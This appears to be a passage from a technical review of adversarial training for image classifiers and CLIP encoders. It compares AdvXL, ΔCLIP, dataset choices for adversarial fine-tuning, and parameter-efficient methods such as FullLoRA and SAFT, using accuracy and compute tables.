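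An ordinarily trained WideResNet-28-10 has 94.8% clean accuracy on RobustBench. Bartoldson and colleagues' best network comes within about a point of that, while Mądry and colleagues' original model is almost 8 points below it. The ordinary network is about a tenth of the size of Bartoldson and colleagues' and was trained without synthetic images. With the same advantages it would probably score higher, so the comparison is only a rough measure of the trade-off. Even so, adversarial training need not reduce clean accuracy as much as it did in early CIFAR-10 models.

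### AdvXL: small images and weak attacks first

These networks and images are all small by current standards. AdvXL, the method from Wang, Li and colleagues, trains much larger vision transformers by combining the mostly weak attacks described earlier with small images.

In the standard recipe for ImageNet, the model first trains on 256 million images, counting repeats, at 112 by 112 pixels with a single-step attack. An image of this size has a quarter as many patches as one at 224 by 224, so each pass takes about a quarter of the computation. A shorter final stage uses 38.4 million images at 224 by 224 pixels and a three-step attack.

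Wang, Li and colleagues tested each part of this design on ViT-Base at a budget of 4/255. The next table shows results for different image sizes in the long first stage, with the final stage kept at full size. Its robust accuracy figures come from a 20-step PGD attack.

| Image width in the first stage | Relative computation | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224 pixels | 1.00 | 75.5 | 54.5 |
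| 160 pixels | 0.50 | 74.7 | 53.9 |
| 112 pixels | 0.25 | 73.0 | 52.5 |
| 96 pixels | 0.18 | 70.0 | 49.9 |

Shrinking the images worked better than hiding parts of them. Using full-size images with 75% of the patches removed at random took the same computation as using 112-pixel images, but clean accuracy fell to 67.3% and robust accuracy to 46.5%. Removing patches may hide the part of an object that identifies it, whereas a smaller image still shows the whole object.

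Strengthening the first-stage attack from one step to three doubled the computation and lowered clean accuracy from 73.0% to 71.8%, while robust accuracy stayed at 52.5%. Without the final stage, the model trained at 112 pixels reached only 68.5% clean and 39.3% robust accuracy. Using the final stage's computation for a longer first stage instead gave much worse results.

Wang, Li and colleagues estimate that using full-size images and strong attacks throughout their largest runs would have taken about 20 times as much computation. That estimate seems to assume training at 336 pixels, the size they used for a brief last stage. At 224 pixels, the figure is closer to eight times.

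### Larger transformers need more varied images

The method made it possible to compare transformers of different sizes on ImageNet and on much larger collections. ImageNet-21K contains about 13 million labelled images in 19,000 classes. LAION-400M and DataComp-1B have about 400 million and 1.3 billion captioned images from the web. On the captioned images, AdvXL trains the image encoder against a frozen text encoder, much as CLIP does.

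| Model | Data added to ImageNet | Images seen in first stage | Operations (10¹⁹) | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | None | 256 million | 2 | 73.0 | 52.5 |
| ViT-Large | None | 256 million | 8 | 74.8 | 54.7 |
| ViT-Huge | None | 256 million | 26 | 76.5 | 54.9 |
| ViT-Large | ImageNet-21K | 256 million | 8 | 75.8 | 56.1 |
| ViT-Large | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 16 | 77.2 | 58.3 |
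| ViT-Huge | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 36 | 79.0 | 60.5 |
| ViT-Large | LAION-400M | 2.56 billion | 43 | 80.5 | 62.2 |
| ViT-Huge | DataComp-1B | 5.12 billion | 174 | 83.3 | 68.2 |

The operations column gives recounted figures, which are four to five times the published ones. The published figures equal the number of weights multiplied by the number of patches, the number of images and K + 1 passes, where K is the number of attack steps. They therefore appear to leave out the backward passes and to count a multiplication and an addition as one operation. The recount uses 2K + 3 units per training step and two operations per weight, which is comparable to how Bartoldson and colleagues count.

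On ImageNet alone, ViT-Huge took more than three times the computation of ViT-Large and gained only 0.2 points of robust accuracy. In the preprint by Wang, Li and colleagues, ViT-Large was ahead, with 55.0% to ViT-Huge's 54.8%, so the two models are best treated as equally robust. ViT-Huge's clean accuracy was 1.7 points higher. It needed more computation partly because it has about twice as many weights, and partly because it used smaller patches and a two-step attack in the first stage.

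More varied data helped ViT-Large without extra computation. Adding ImageNet-21K while keeping the number of images seen the same raised clean accuracy by 1.0 point and robust accuracy by 1.4. With that dataset and a longer schedule, ViT-Huge beat ViT-Large by 2.2 points in robust accuracy and 1.8 in clean accuracy. This fits the CIFAR-10 law, in which a larger model can reduce only one term and the data limits the rest.

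The model, dataset and schedule change together in the last two rows, so their individual effects can't be separated. The rows do show that robustness and clean accuracy don't have to move in opposite directions as adversarial training grows.

The largest model, ViT-g, has about a billion weights. After training on DataComp-1B and a short final stage at 336 pixels, it reached 83.9% clean accuracy and 71.0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. The best earlier ImageNet model in Wang, Li and colleagues' comparison had reached 78.9% and 59.6%. ViT-Huge, trained the same way, had the same clean accuracy as ViT-g and 69.8% robust accuracy, so moving up to ViT-g added 1.2 percentage points of robust accuracy and required about 60% more computation.

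By the recount, training ViT-g took about 2.9 × 10²¹ operations, twice as many as the record CIFAR-10 network. The published figure of 6.3 × 10²⁰ would put it below that network. A much larger model can therefore train on a web-scale dataset with a similar amount of compute, mainly because AdvXL uses few attack steps and small images. Training the CIFAR-10 network required ten attack steps and the extra passes of TRADES for every image.

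Results from small models can also lead to the wrong choice of architecture. When trained on ImageNet alone, the convolutional network ConvNeXt-B was more robust than the transformer ViT-Base, at 54.2% compared with 52.5%. When larger versions of both were trained with LAION-400M, the transformer was more robust, at 62.2% compared with 58.5%.

### Current records and the objection to synthetic images

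Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, raised robust accuracy on ImageNet to 71.54% under AutoAttack by increasing both the model size and the amount of synthetic data. They had to change the training strategy because the loss oscillated and the model overfit to its attacked images. Their result is only half a percentage point above ViT-g's, but it suggests that generated images can be an alternative to a billion captioned pictures from the web.

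Progress on smaller datasets has been slow. In April 2026, Bartoldson and colleagues' model still ranked first on RobustBench for CIFAR-10, with 73.71% robust accuracy. The same network with an add-on called MeanSparse had scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but it scored only 73.10% under a stronger attack adapted to the add-on. On CIFAR-100, the best robust accuracy on RobustBench was 42.66%, from a paper published in 2023.

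The ten highest-ranked CIFAR-10 entries all depend on synthetic training images. *Rethinking RobustBench* (Pan, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that this inflates their scores. A generator that produces many millions of small images will, by chance, produce some that closely resemble test images. The paper compares the images by their features and finds that the synthetic sets were more similar to the test set than the original training images were. The test images with the closest synthetic matches also gained the most robustness.

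One experiment trained a model on only the synthetic images most similar to the test set. About 1% of the full collection gave robustness comparable to training on all of it. Selecting that 1% requires the test images, so the method can't produce a better classifier for new images. The result suggests that much of the benefit of a huge synthetic set comes from a small number of images that closely resemble the test images.

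If this objection is right, part of the D term in the CIFAR-10 scaling law reflects the growing chance that a training image nearly matches a test image, rather than better general robustness. The objection is weaker against comparisons of model size, because networks of every size can train on the same images, though larger networks might be better at remembering near-matches. Testing the ranked models on newly collected photographs of the same ten classes would show how much of their advantage remains.

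The objection doesn't apply directly to AdvXL, which trained on real web images. But a billion images could also include close matches to ImageNet's test images, so a similar check would be useful.

### Size trends without adversarial training

Claims that larger models are naturally more robust often refer to a different kind of test. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 models with 20 million to 2.9 billion weights, trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. None of the models were adversarially trained.

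The alterations in this comparison included changes of colour, overlaid geometric patterns, blur and other corruptions, and artistic versions of objects. The alterations had no size limit and did not use the model's gradients. Zimmerli and colleagues measured the attack success rate, the share of images that a model classified correctly before the alteration and incorrectly after it.

For a model with N weights, the average success rate in percent was about

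$$\mathrm{ASR} = 141.2 - 13.4\,\log_{10} N$$

The formula gives a success rate of 34% for a model with 100 million weights and 21% for one with a billion. A tenfold increase in training data lowered the rate by only 3.2 points. Larger models usually have larger training sets, so the team also fitted both factors together. In the joint fit, a tenfold increase in model size lowered the success rate by 12.5 points, and a tenfold increase in data lowered it by 0.5.

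This seems to contradict the AdvXL results, in which ViT-Huge needed more data before it was clearly more robust than ViT-Large, because the two studies measure different abilities. A model can handle blur, odd colours and drawings well but still fail on small changes computed from its own gradients. Undefended CLIP, for example, recognises most artistic renditions of objects but fails completely under a 4/255 attack. Zimmerli and colleagues leave gradient-based attacks to future work, so their formula cannot predict how much robustness a larger model would gain from adversarial training.

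The 36 models also differ in architecture, training method and image selection. DINOv2's largest version, trained on 142 million carefully selected images, had the lowest attack success rate, 10.3%. Some models trained on over a hundred times as many images had slightly higher rates.

### Whether larger models forget more

None of these scaling results measures forgetting, because the CIFAR-10 networks and the AdvXL models, like ΔCLIP, were trained adversarially from the start and had no earlier abilities to lose.

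The FARE results for CLIP are weak evidence that larger encoders lose less clean accuracy. At 4/255, average clean accuracy on thirteen other datasets fell by 19.3 points for the ViT-B/32 that Khodabandeh's team tested and by 12.0 points for the ViT-L/14 that Schlarmann's team tested. At 2/255, the losses were 9.9 and 6.1 points. Size is only one possible reason. The larger encoder also divides an image into about five times as many patches, which could help it keep fine details, and the two teams may have used different training settings. The averages also don't separate accuracy lost to forgetting from accuracy that any robust encoder would lose.

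A better test should be computationally feasible. Two epochs of TeCoA on ImageNet with a ten-step attack take about 9 × 10¹⁸ operations for ViT-L/14 and would take about 7 × 10²⁰ for a transformer with 22 billion weights and the same patch size. The larger run would need about half the computation of the record CIFAR-10 run and a quarter of ViT-g's. Memory would be the harder problem, since the weights, gradients and optimiser states alone would need 352 GB.

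A useful experiment would fine-tune CLIP encoders of several sizes with the same patch width, pretraining data, fine-tuning images and perturbation budget. It would also include a control at each size, fine-tuned without attacks, because how much an encoder forgets under ordinary training may also depend on its size.

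## How the choice of training data changes the loss of clean performance

Broader training data reduces the loss of clean accuracy but does not remove it. In the closest available test, replacing ImageNet with captioned web images recovered about a quarter of the clean accuracy CLIP had lost. The main evidence against narrow data is ΔCLIP, which Wang and colleagues trained on web-scale data. It kept most of ordinary CLIP's clean performance even though every weight of its image encoder was trained adversarially. But ΔCLIP differs from a fine-tuned CLIP in many ways besides its data. Experiments that change little except the fine-tuning dataset show smaller and less consistent benefits.

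### How ΔCLIP learns from captions

ΔCLIP's training follows CLIP's original training but attacks the images. For a batch of N attacked images z with captions t, the loss is

$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{\cos(\phi(z_i),\psi(t_i))/\tau}}{\sum_{k}e^{\cos(\phi(z_i),\psi(t_k))/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{\cos(\phi(z_i),\psi(t_i))/\tau}}{\sum_{k}e^{\cos(\phi(z_k),\psi(t_i))/\tau}}\right]$$

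The first fraction is the probability of picking the right caption for an image, and the second is the probability of picking the right image for a caption. PGD alters the images to raise this loss, so that they match the wrong captions.

TeCoA's loss has only the first part, and it compares every image with the same 1,000 class names. In ΔCLIP's training, the texts each image is compared with change from batch to batch. If one caption in a batch mentions an Audi and another a BMW, the encoder has to tell the two makes apart, which it doesn't have to do when both are labeled "sports car".

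Wang and colleagues first trained the text encoder on clean data and then froze it, so the image encoder learned from scratch against fixed text embeddings. The images came from DataComp-1B. Half of the captions were the original web text and half were synthetic descriptions. They also added CoCa's captioning loss, which trains the model to write captions, because it improved both clean and robust performance in early experiments.

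Training had three stages, and most of it used small images and a weak attack:

| Stage | Images seen | Image width | Attack steps | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.12 billion | 112 pixels | 2 | 4/255 |
| 2 | 512 million | 224 pixels | 3 | 4/255 |
| 3 | 128 million | 336 pixels | 4 | 8/255 |

The run took about a week on a TPU v4-512 pod. The 512 is the number of processor cores. Each chip has two, so the pod has 256 chips and the run used about 43,000 chip-hours.

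Training ΔCLIP's image encoder took about 5.4 × 10²¹ operations, by the earlier count of 2K + 3 units per training step. That is roughly 600 times as many as two epochs of TeCoA on ViT-L/14. The same schedule without attacks would have taken about 2 × 10²¹, so the attacks multiplied the computation by only 2.7. ΔCLIP needed so much computation mainly because it trained a large encoder from scratch on billions of images.

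### Clean and robust accuracy beside ordinary CLIP

The table compares ΔCLIP with two ordinary models. The first is OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels, the resolution ΔCLIP uses. The second is OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, with a ViT-L/14 encoder trained on LAION-400M. The last column gives ΔCLIP's accuracy under a 4/255 attack on 1,000 images from each dataset.

| Dataset | OpenAI CLIP, clean | OpenCLIP, clean | ΔCLIP, clean | ΔCLIP, robust |
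|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6 | 72.8 | 74.8 | 60.0 |
| ImageNet-A | 77.5 | 46.5 | 46.1 | 21.6 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 61.0 | 59.6 | 68.3 | 57.4 |
| ObjectNet | 71.7 | 59.9 | 63.3 | 42.9 |
| Stanford Cars | 79.4 | 89.6 | 91.7 | 88.0 |
| FGVC Aircraft | 33.3 | 25.0 | 40.3 | 30.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9 | 94.7 | 95.1 | 68.0 |
| EuroSAT | 61.4 | 62.3 | 37.8 | 5.0 |
| Average of 14 datasets without ImageNet | 73.2 | 69.8 | 70.9 | 54.2 |

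On the same fourteen datasets, the TeCoA encoder trained at 4/255 averaged 48.7% clean and 23.8% robust accuracy. ΔCLIP scores far higher on both, and its clean average is within about 2 points of OpenAI's CLIP. Adversarially training every weight does not by itself cause a loss of clean accuracy as large as TeCoA's.

Neither ordinary model is a good control, however. ΔCLIP has a ViT-Huge encoder, while theirs are ViT-Large. Its dataset is about three times as large as either of theirs, and its training also used the synthetic captions and the captioning loss. Each of these differences could raise clean accuracy and hide some of the loss caused by adversarial training.

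The two ordinary models also show how much the choice of web data matters without any attack. At 224 pixels, OpenAI's CLIP scores 70.8% on ImageNet-A and OpenCLIP only 46.5%, although their encoders are the same size. ΔCLIP's 46.1% on that dataset may therefore have little to do with adversarial training. Wang and colleagues similarly note that OpenAI's private training data tends to give good results on ImageNet-A. ΔCLIP's 91.7% on Stanford Cars may also have little to do with adversarial training, since OpenCLIP reaches 89.6% there.

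ΔCLIP's loss of clean accuracy on EuroSAT is harder to explain away. It scores 37.8% on these satellite images, while both ordinary models score above 61%. Its robust accuracy is 5.0%, compared with 6.5% for the TeCoA encoder and 11.1% for the FARE encoder, both trained at 4/255. Random guessing among the ten classes would give 10%.

ΔCLIP did not start from a pretrained image encoder, so forgetting cannot explain its poor accuracy on EuroSAT's satellite images. The classes may depend on faint textures that a robust encoder has to ignore, or DataComp-1B may contain too few satellite images. If textures are the reason, some of the loss on EuroSAT that looked like forgetting in TeCoA and FARE is a trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy. A ViT-Huge trained on the same images and captions without adversarial training would help separate these explanations, but the published comparison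 does not include one.

Because ΔCLIP started from scratch, it also cannot show whether broad data would protect an existing encoder during fine-tuning.

### Chat models built on ΔCLIP

ΔCLIP also works well as the image encoder in LLaVA. Wang and colleagues used it to build ΔLLaVA, following LLaVA's usual training recipe. ΔLLaVA scored 45.1% on TextVQA and 84.8 on POPE, compared with 46.1% and 85.9 for LLaVA with OpenAI's 336-pixel CLIP. LLaVA with the TeCoA encoder did far worse on both benchmarks.

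Some of this advantage may come from ΔLLaVA's connecting network, which learned to use ΔCLIP's embeddings, while the TeCoA version kept LLaVA's original network.

The team then trained the chat model itself on attacked images, a step they call adversarial visual instruction tuning. The attack changes an image so that the language model predicts the wrong next word, and training teaches it to predict the right one anyway. They named the resulting models Δ²LLaVA.

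| Model | VQAv2, clean | VQAv2 at 4/255 | VQAv2 at 8/255 | TextVQA, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ΔLLaVA | 74.8 | 59.6 | 41.1 | 42.7 |
| Δ²LLaVA trained at 4/255 | 73.8 | 64.9 | 43.9 | 43.3 |
| Δ²LLaVA trained at 8/255 | 69.5 | 61.0 | 52.4 | 38.2 |

Training with the smaller budget lowered clean accuracy on general questions by 1 point and raised accuracy under an attack of that size by 5.3 points. Training with the larger budget protected the model much better at 8/255 but lowered clean accuracy on both tests. This second training run took about a day and a half on 32 Nvidia A5000 GPUs, or roughly 1,150 GPU-hours.

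When Wang and colleagues tried the same tuning on a LLaVA with ordinary CLIP, the result was "a completely crashed model". The evidence doesn't show that this was a failure of full-parameter adversarial training. The successful Δ²LLaVA runs used LoRA to reduce the resources needed for training, and they also trained the image encoder at a twentieth of the base learning rate. Wang and colleagues report the crash in one sentence, without giving the settings or listing the weights that changed.

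The starting encoder is a more likely cause, since Ngnawé and colleagues saw similar failures when they trained ordinary pretrained models on full-strength attacks from the first step. Their solution was to raise the attack budget gradually, which might also have worked for the crashed run.

### Fine-tuning CLIP on web images instead of ImageNet

*Finetune Like You Pretrain* comes closest to testing the effect of the data itself. It adversarially fine-tuned the same CLIP ViT-B/32 on different datasets, including one million image and caption pairs from LAION-400M, slightly fewer than the number of images in ImageNet. It used a contrastive loss like ΔCLIP's on these pairs and also applied that loss to ImageNet with its class names, which separates the effect of the loss from the effect of the data. All the attacks had two steps and a budget of 1/255.

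| Training data | Loss | Clean, 14 datasets | Robust, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original CLIP) | – | 62.0 | 0.1 |
| ImageNet, class names | TeCoA | 51.4 | 32.2 |
| ImageNet, class names | Contrastive | 51.7 | 31.2 |
| Web images, captions | Contrastive | 54.3 | 34.9 |
| Web images, captions | Contrastive with feature penalty | 57.5 | 35.0 |
| ImageNet, no text | FARE | 59.5 | 21.0 |

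Changing only the loss function made almost no difference to clean accuracy. Also switching the training data to web captions raised it by another 2.6 points, about a quarter of the 10 points that CLIP had lost, and improved robustness. Clean accuracy was still almost 8 points below the original CLIP's, even though web captions are much closer to CLIP's original training data.

A smaller experiment in the same paper suggests that most of this remaining loss comes from the attacks. Without attacks, fine-tuning CLIP on 100,000 web pairs left average accuracy at about 62%, while fine-tuning on 100,000 images from the narrower ImageNet dataset lowered it by 1.6 points to 60.5%. These runs used a tenth of the web pairs and half the learning rate of the main experiment, so they are only an approximate control.

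The feature penalty raised clean accuracy by 3.2 points, slightly more than the web data did. It keeps the new model's embedding of an attacked image close to both the original CLIP's embedding of that attacked image and the new model's embedding of the clean image. Adding the same penalty to TeCoA on ImageNet raised clean accuracy by only 1 point. Varied images may make such a penalty more useful, but the two runs also used different losses, which could explain some of the difference.

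FARE kept the most clean accuracy despite training on ImageNet, but it was much less robust than the other methods. This comparison therefore cannot show that, at equal robustness, FARE's objective preserves CLIP's clean accuracy better than broad data does.

Web data helped most where ImageNet's labels are coarse. On Stanford Cars, for example, clean accuracy was 34.1% with TeCoA and 45.0% with the contrastive loss on web data, compared with 52.1% for the original CLIP. On Oxford Pets, clean accuracy was slightly lower with web data (79.7%) than with TeCoA (82.0%), probably because ImageNet has many classes for dog breeds.

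Fine-tuning on web images instead of ImageNet barely reduced the loss of accuracy on the difficult photographs in ImageNet-A. The original CLIP scored 29.7% on them, PMG-AFT, fine-tuned on ImageNet, scored 12.3%, and the web-trained model with all its penalties scored 13.3%. On ObjectNet, the two fine-tuned models were also within a point of each other and about 11 points below the original. This suggests that the loss on ImageNet-A isn't only due to CLIP forgetting unusual images after training on typical ones. If it were, a million varied web images should have reduced it more.

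Training data can also be narrow in its text. To test this, the researchers used a vision-language model to caption every ImageNet image and fine-tuned CLIP on those captions. Average robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 33.9% for PMG-AFT with class names, 36.9% with the captioned ImageNet images and 37.7% with web images and captions. Most of the gain came without changing the images, but the captioned run also had the feature penalty, which PMG-AFT lacks. The paper gives only robust accuracy for the captioned run, so its effect on clean accuracy is unknown.

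### When captioned images do not help

*Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* reports a contrary result from fine-tuning CLIP ViT-B/16 at 2/255 with seven methods, once on ImageNet and once on CC3M, a collection of about three million captioned web images. For six of the seven methods, average clean accuracy on sixteen datasets was 0.1 to 2.5 points lower with CC3M than with ImageNet. TeCoA had the largest drop, from 53.4% to 50.9%. The seventh method, which preserves CLIP's attention maps, was 3.4 points more accurate with CC3M.

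FARE gives the clearest comparison because its loss does not use text, whereas the other methods' training loss may have changed along with the data. FARE's clean accuracy fell from 60.3% with ImageNet to 59.4% with CC3M, and its robust accuracy fell from 32.7% to 30.1%.

The sixteen test datasets slightly favour ImageNet training because they include ImageNet and two of its variants. This could explain differences of a few tenths of a point, but it is less likely to explain all of TeCoA's drop. On current evidence, training on a few million web images instead of ImageNet changes clean accuracy by a few points at most, and sometimes lowers it.

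The differences are much larger when the fine-tuning dataset is smaller than ImageNet. *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025) tests CLIP encoders fine-tuned at 1/255 on the much smaller Tiny-ImageNet. The table compares them with the ImageNet versions from *Finetune Like You Pretrain*. The task in Country211 is to identify the country where a photograph was taken.

| Dataset | Original CLIP | TeCoA, Tiny-ImageNet | TeCoA, ImageNet | FARE, Tiny-ImageNet | FARE, ImageNet |
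|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 65.6 | 36.7 | 51.6 | 48.0 | 61.9 |
| FGVC Aircraft | 20.2 | 5.4 | 13.4 | 10.8 | 18.7 |
| Country211 | 15.3 | 4.8 | 8.1 | 9.3 | 12.5 |

On flowers, TeCoA lost about twice as much clean performance when trained on Tiny-ImageNet as when trained on ImageNet, and FARE lost more than four times as much. The two papers' scores for the original CLIP differ by at most 0.2 points on flowers and aircraft, so their tests are probably comparable. However, their training settings may differ, and Tiny-ImageNet's images are only 64 pixels wide, so training on them could make the encoder ignore fine detail regardless of the dataset's size. Still, the results suggest that a very small dataset does serious harm and that adding variety helps less once the dataset is as large as ImageNet.

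### What broadly pretrained models lose on small datasets

Fine-tuning on a small dataset can damage a model even without adversarial attacks. In *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*, Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) used ordinary fine-tuning to train a separate model on each of eight variants of ImageNet, such as sketches, cartoons and blurred photographs, and tested each model on the other seven. They use "robustness" to mean accuracy on unusual images, not resistance to an attacker.

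The models with the broadest pretraining lost the most accuracy. With SGD at a learning rate of 0.001, a ViT-B/16 pretrained on LAION-2B, a set of two billion captioned images, lost an average of 38.1 points. One pretrained on the 14 million images of ImageNet-21K lost 5.5 points, and one pretrained only on ImageNet gained 1.3. The LAION-2B model started with the highest accuracy but ended below the model pretrained only on ImageNet.

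These models also differ in how they were trained, since the LAION-2B model was first trained as a CLIP model and the other two were trained on class labels. Hwang and colleagues therefore compared ViT-B/32 CLIP models pretrained on different amounts of data. The average loss was 7.3 points after pretraining on 100 million LAION images, 23.8 after 400 million and 33.0 after two billion.

The severity of the collapse depends heavily on the optimiser settings. Lowering the learning rate of SGD mostly delayed the loss. With AdamW at a learning rate of 0.00001, the LAION-2B ViT-B/16 lost only 4.8 points while still fitting the fine-tuning data almost perfectly. The model pretrained on OpenAI's 400 million images lost 5.7 points, and these two losses were still the largest. CLIP models that kept their text classifier lost between 0.9 and 2.6 points. More pretraining data therefore need not make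 a model fragile, though it does mean the model has more to lose if fine-tuning is badly tuned.

The amount of fine-tuning data also mattered. All the ViT-B/16 models in the main comparison had already trained on ImageNet's large training set, and the LAION-2B model still recognised unusual images well. When Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned that model further on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, its accuracy on artistic renditions fell by 32.5 points, although the classes and the kind of photograph were the same. The optimiser settings probably changed and may have contributed, but a separate experiment that varied the number of ImageNet training images per class also found the worst losses with the smallest sets.

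Fine-tuning on a narrow dataset can remove most of a model's general ability, even without any attack. When Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned a LAION-2B CLIP model on Stanford Cars with the harsher SGD setting, its ImageNet accuracy fell from 66.6% to 6.8%.

Freezing most of the weights with LoRA did not reliably prevent the damage. With an ordinary ImageNet classifier, the LAION-2B ViT-B/16 lost an average of 38.1 points under full-parameter training and 3.6 under LoRA, but Hwang and colleagues note that LoRA rarely learned much from the fine-tuning data in that setting. With CLIP's text classifier, the model lost 37.4 points under full-parameter training and 52.5 under LoRA. LoRA did better again with the smaller ViT-B/32, which lost 19.4 points compared with 33.0 under full-parameter training.

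## Full-parameter training compared with updating few parameters

Adversarial training that updates only a few percent of a model's weights usually gives slightly less robustness than full-parameter training. It saves a lot of storage, some memory and little computation. Its effect on clean accuracy is less clear. With the same model size, dataset and attack budget, one study found a gain of 4 points over full-parameter training, and another found a loss of more than 5. Nearly all these comparisons test models only on the dataset used for fine-tuning, so they cannot detect forgetting.

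### FullLoRA and layer normalisation

Yuan and colleagues looked for what ordinary LoRA misses by comparing two versions of ViT-Base on CIFAR-10, one trained on clean images and one trained adversarially. For each of the 12 layers, they averaged the absolute values of every kind of parameter. The two versions differed most in layer normalisation, a step that comes before each self-attention block and each two-layer network. It shifts and rescales a patch's vector x so that its values have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then multiplies each value by a learned scale α and adds a learned bias β:

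$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \alpha \cdot \frac{x-\mu(x)}{\sigma(x)} + \beta$$

Ordinary LoRA corrects the weight matrices but leaves α and β at the values they had after clean pretraining. FullLoRA gives each low-rank correction a trainable layer normalisation of its own, so a frozen matrix W₀ with its correction computes

$$h = W_0\,x + BA\,\mathrm{LN}(x)$$

LoRA is usually added to self-attention and the two-layer feed-forward networks. FullLoRA also adds it to the first layer, which turns image patches into vectors, and to the final classifier.

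LoRA normally lets the user add BA to W₀ after training. The extra normalisation prevents this because σ(x) differs from one input to the next, so the model has to compute the correction separately every time it runs. Yuan and colleagues describe this extra computation as negligible.

ViT-Base was trained for 40 epochs against a ten-step attack. Each cell below gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under AutoAttack, except in the last column, which gives training times for the three methods in the same order.

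| Dataset | Full-parameter | LoRA | FullLoRA | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.8 / 48.3 | 84.1 / 45.1 | 87.2 / 47.0 | 11.2, 8.1, 8.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 61.0 / 27.5 | 63.9 / 22.5 | 61.2 / 25.8 | 11.2, 8.1, 8.4 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 44.8 / 22.1 | 45.1 / 18.4 | 45.3 / 20.8 | 23.0, 16.3, 16.6 |
| ImageNet | 73.8 / 47.4 | 73.8 / 42.3 | 74.0 / 45.2 | 207, 151, 153 |

FullLoRA closed more than half of the robustness gap between LoRA and full-parameter training, but remained 1.3 to 2.2 points less robust than full-parameter training. Its clean accuracy was 4 points higher than full-parameter training's on CIFAR-10 and about the same on the other three datasets. On CIFAR-10, it trained 4.85 million weights instead of 85.15 million, which reduces the file for each task from about 341 MB to 19 MB.

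The layer normalisation improved robustness less than the wider coverage did. On CIFAR-10, extending plain LoRA to the first layer and the classifier raised robust accuracy from 45.1% to 46.3%. Adding the normalisation raised it to 46.9%, and raised clean accuracy from 85.6% to 87.1%. Yuan and colleagues also trained only the model's existing scales and biases, where the two versions had differed most, and got 35.6% clean and 21.0% robust accuracy. A large change in a parameter's average size is therefore a poor guide to what a model needs to become robust.

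### Updating only the weights with the largest gradients

Wang, Ding and Wang argue that the low-rank form is the wrong restriction. They adversarially trained ViT-Base on CIFAR-10 and summed the magnitude of each weight's gradient over the run. The top 5% of weights accounted for 67.7% of the total. The share was similar on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, but 43% for ResNet-50, a convolutional network.

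Their method, sparse adversarial fine-tuning or SAFT, starts with one epoch of adversarial training to score each weight by its average gradient size on attacked images:

$$s_i = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\left|\frac{\partial L(\theta, x+\delta, y)}{\partial \theta_i}\right|\right]$$

It then picks the 5% of weights with the highest scores, searching only the matrices in self-attention and the two-layer networks, and freezes everything else for the rest of training. For ViT-Base, the paper lists 3.1 million trainable weights, or 3.6% of the model. The method adds no modules, so the finished model runs exactly as the original did.

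The next table uses the same format as the last one, with ViT-Base and a budget of 8/255.

| Dataset | Full-parameter | LoRA | SAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.04 / 41.16 | 79.51 / 38.63 | 82.55 / 41.61 |
| CIFAR-100 | 64.14 / 22.58 | 60.78 / 19.76 | 62.60 / 21.80 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 58.82 / 14.92 | 55.53 / 4.89 | 54.40 / 14.34 |

SAFT came within one percentage point of full-parameter training in robust accuracy on all three datasets and was slightly ahead on CIFAR-10. With other models, its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was lower than full-parameter training's, by 2.1 points with the smaller ViT-S and by 2.7 points with Swin-B, a transformer that computes attention within local windows.

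Full-parameter training kept the most clean accuracy in all of these comparisons. SAFT's clean accuracy rose from 81.5% to 82.7% as Wang, Ding and Wang increased the share of weights it could change from 1% to 7%. Accuracy was 85.0% when every weight could change. These figures suggest that changing many weights is not what ruins clean accuracy on the training task.

The ranking by clean accuracy depends on the loss, however. With TRADES, which trains on clean images as well as attacked ones, clean accuracy was 86.2% for full-parameter training, 86.3% for LoRA and 87.0% for SAFT. LoRA no longer had its 5.5-point deficit to full-parameter training, but it was still 3.4 points less robust. With MART, which gives extra weight to misclassified images, clean accuracy was 9 points lower with LoRA than with full-parameter training, and 5 points lower with SAFT.

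### Why the studies disagree about clean accuracy

Lv, Cao and colleagues (2024) also compared FullLoRA with full-parameter training in *Hyper Adversarial Tuning for Boosting Adversarial Robustness of Pretrained Large Vision Models*. That makes three such comparisons for ViT-Base on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Cells again give clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Study | Full-parameter | FullLoRA |
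|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | 82.8 / 48.3 | 87.2 / 47.0 |
| Lv and colleagues | 87.2 / 48.6 | 87.6 / 47.1 |
| Wang, Ding and Wang | 85.0 / 41.2 | 79.6 / 39.1 |

All three found that FullLoRA was 1.3 to 2.1 points less robust than full-parameter training. They disagree only about clean accuracy. FullLoRA's clean accuracy is almost the same in the first two rows, but the full-parameter baseline's differs by more than 4 points. Most of the gain Yuan and colleagues report on CIFAR-10 therefore seems to come from a weak baseline.

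In the third row, by contrast, LoRA may be poorly tuned. Wang, Ding and Wang list a single learning rate, 0.04. Yuan and colleagues used 0.1 for full-parameter training and 5, fifty times as high, for LoRA and FullLoRA.

LoRA can need a much higher rate because of how it starts. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to the full matrix and η the learning rate. Full-parameter training changes the matrix by −ηG. In LoRA, B starts at zero, so A has no gradient at first and only B moves. The first update changes the matrix by

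$$\Delta W = -\eta\, G A^{\top} A$$

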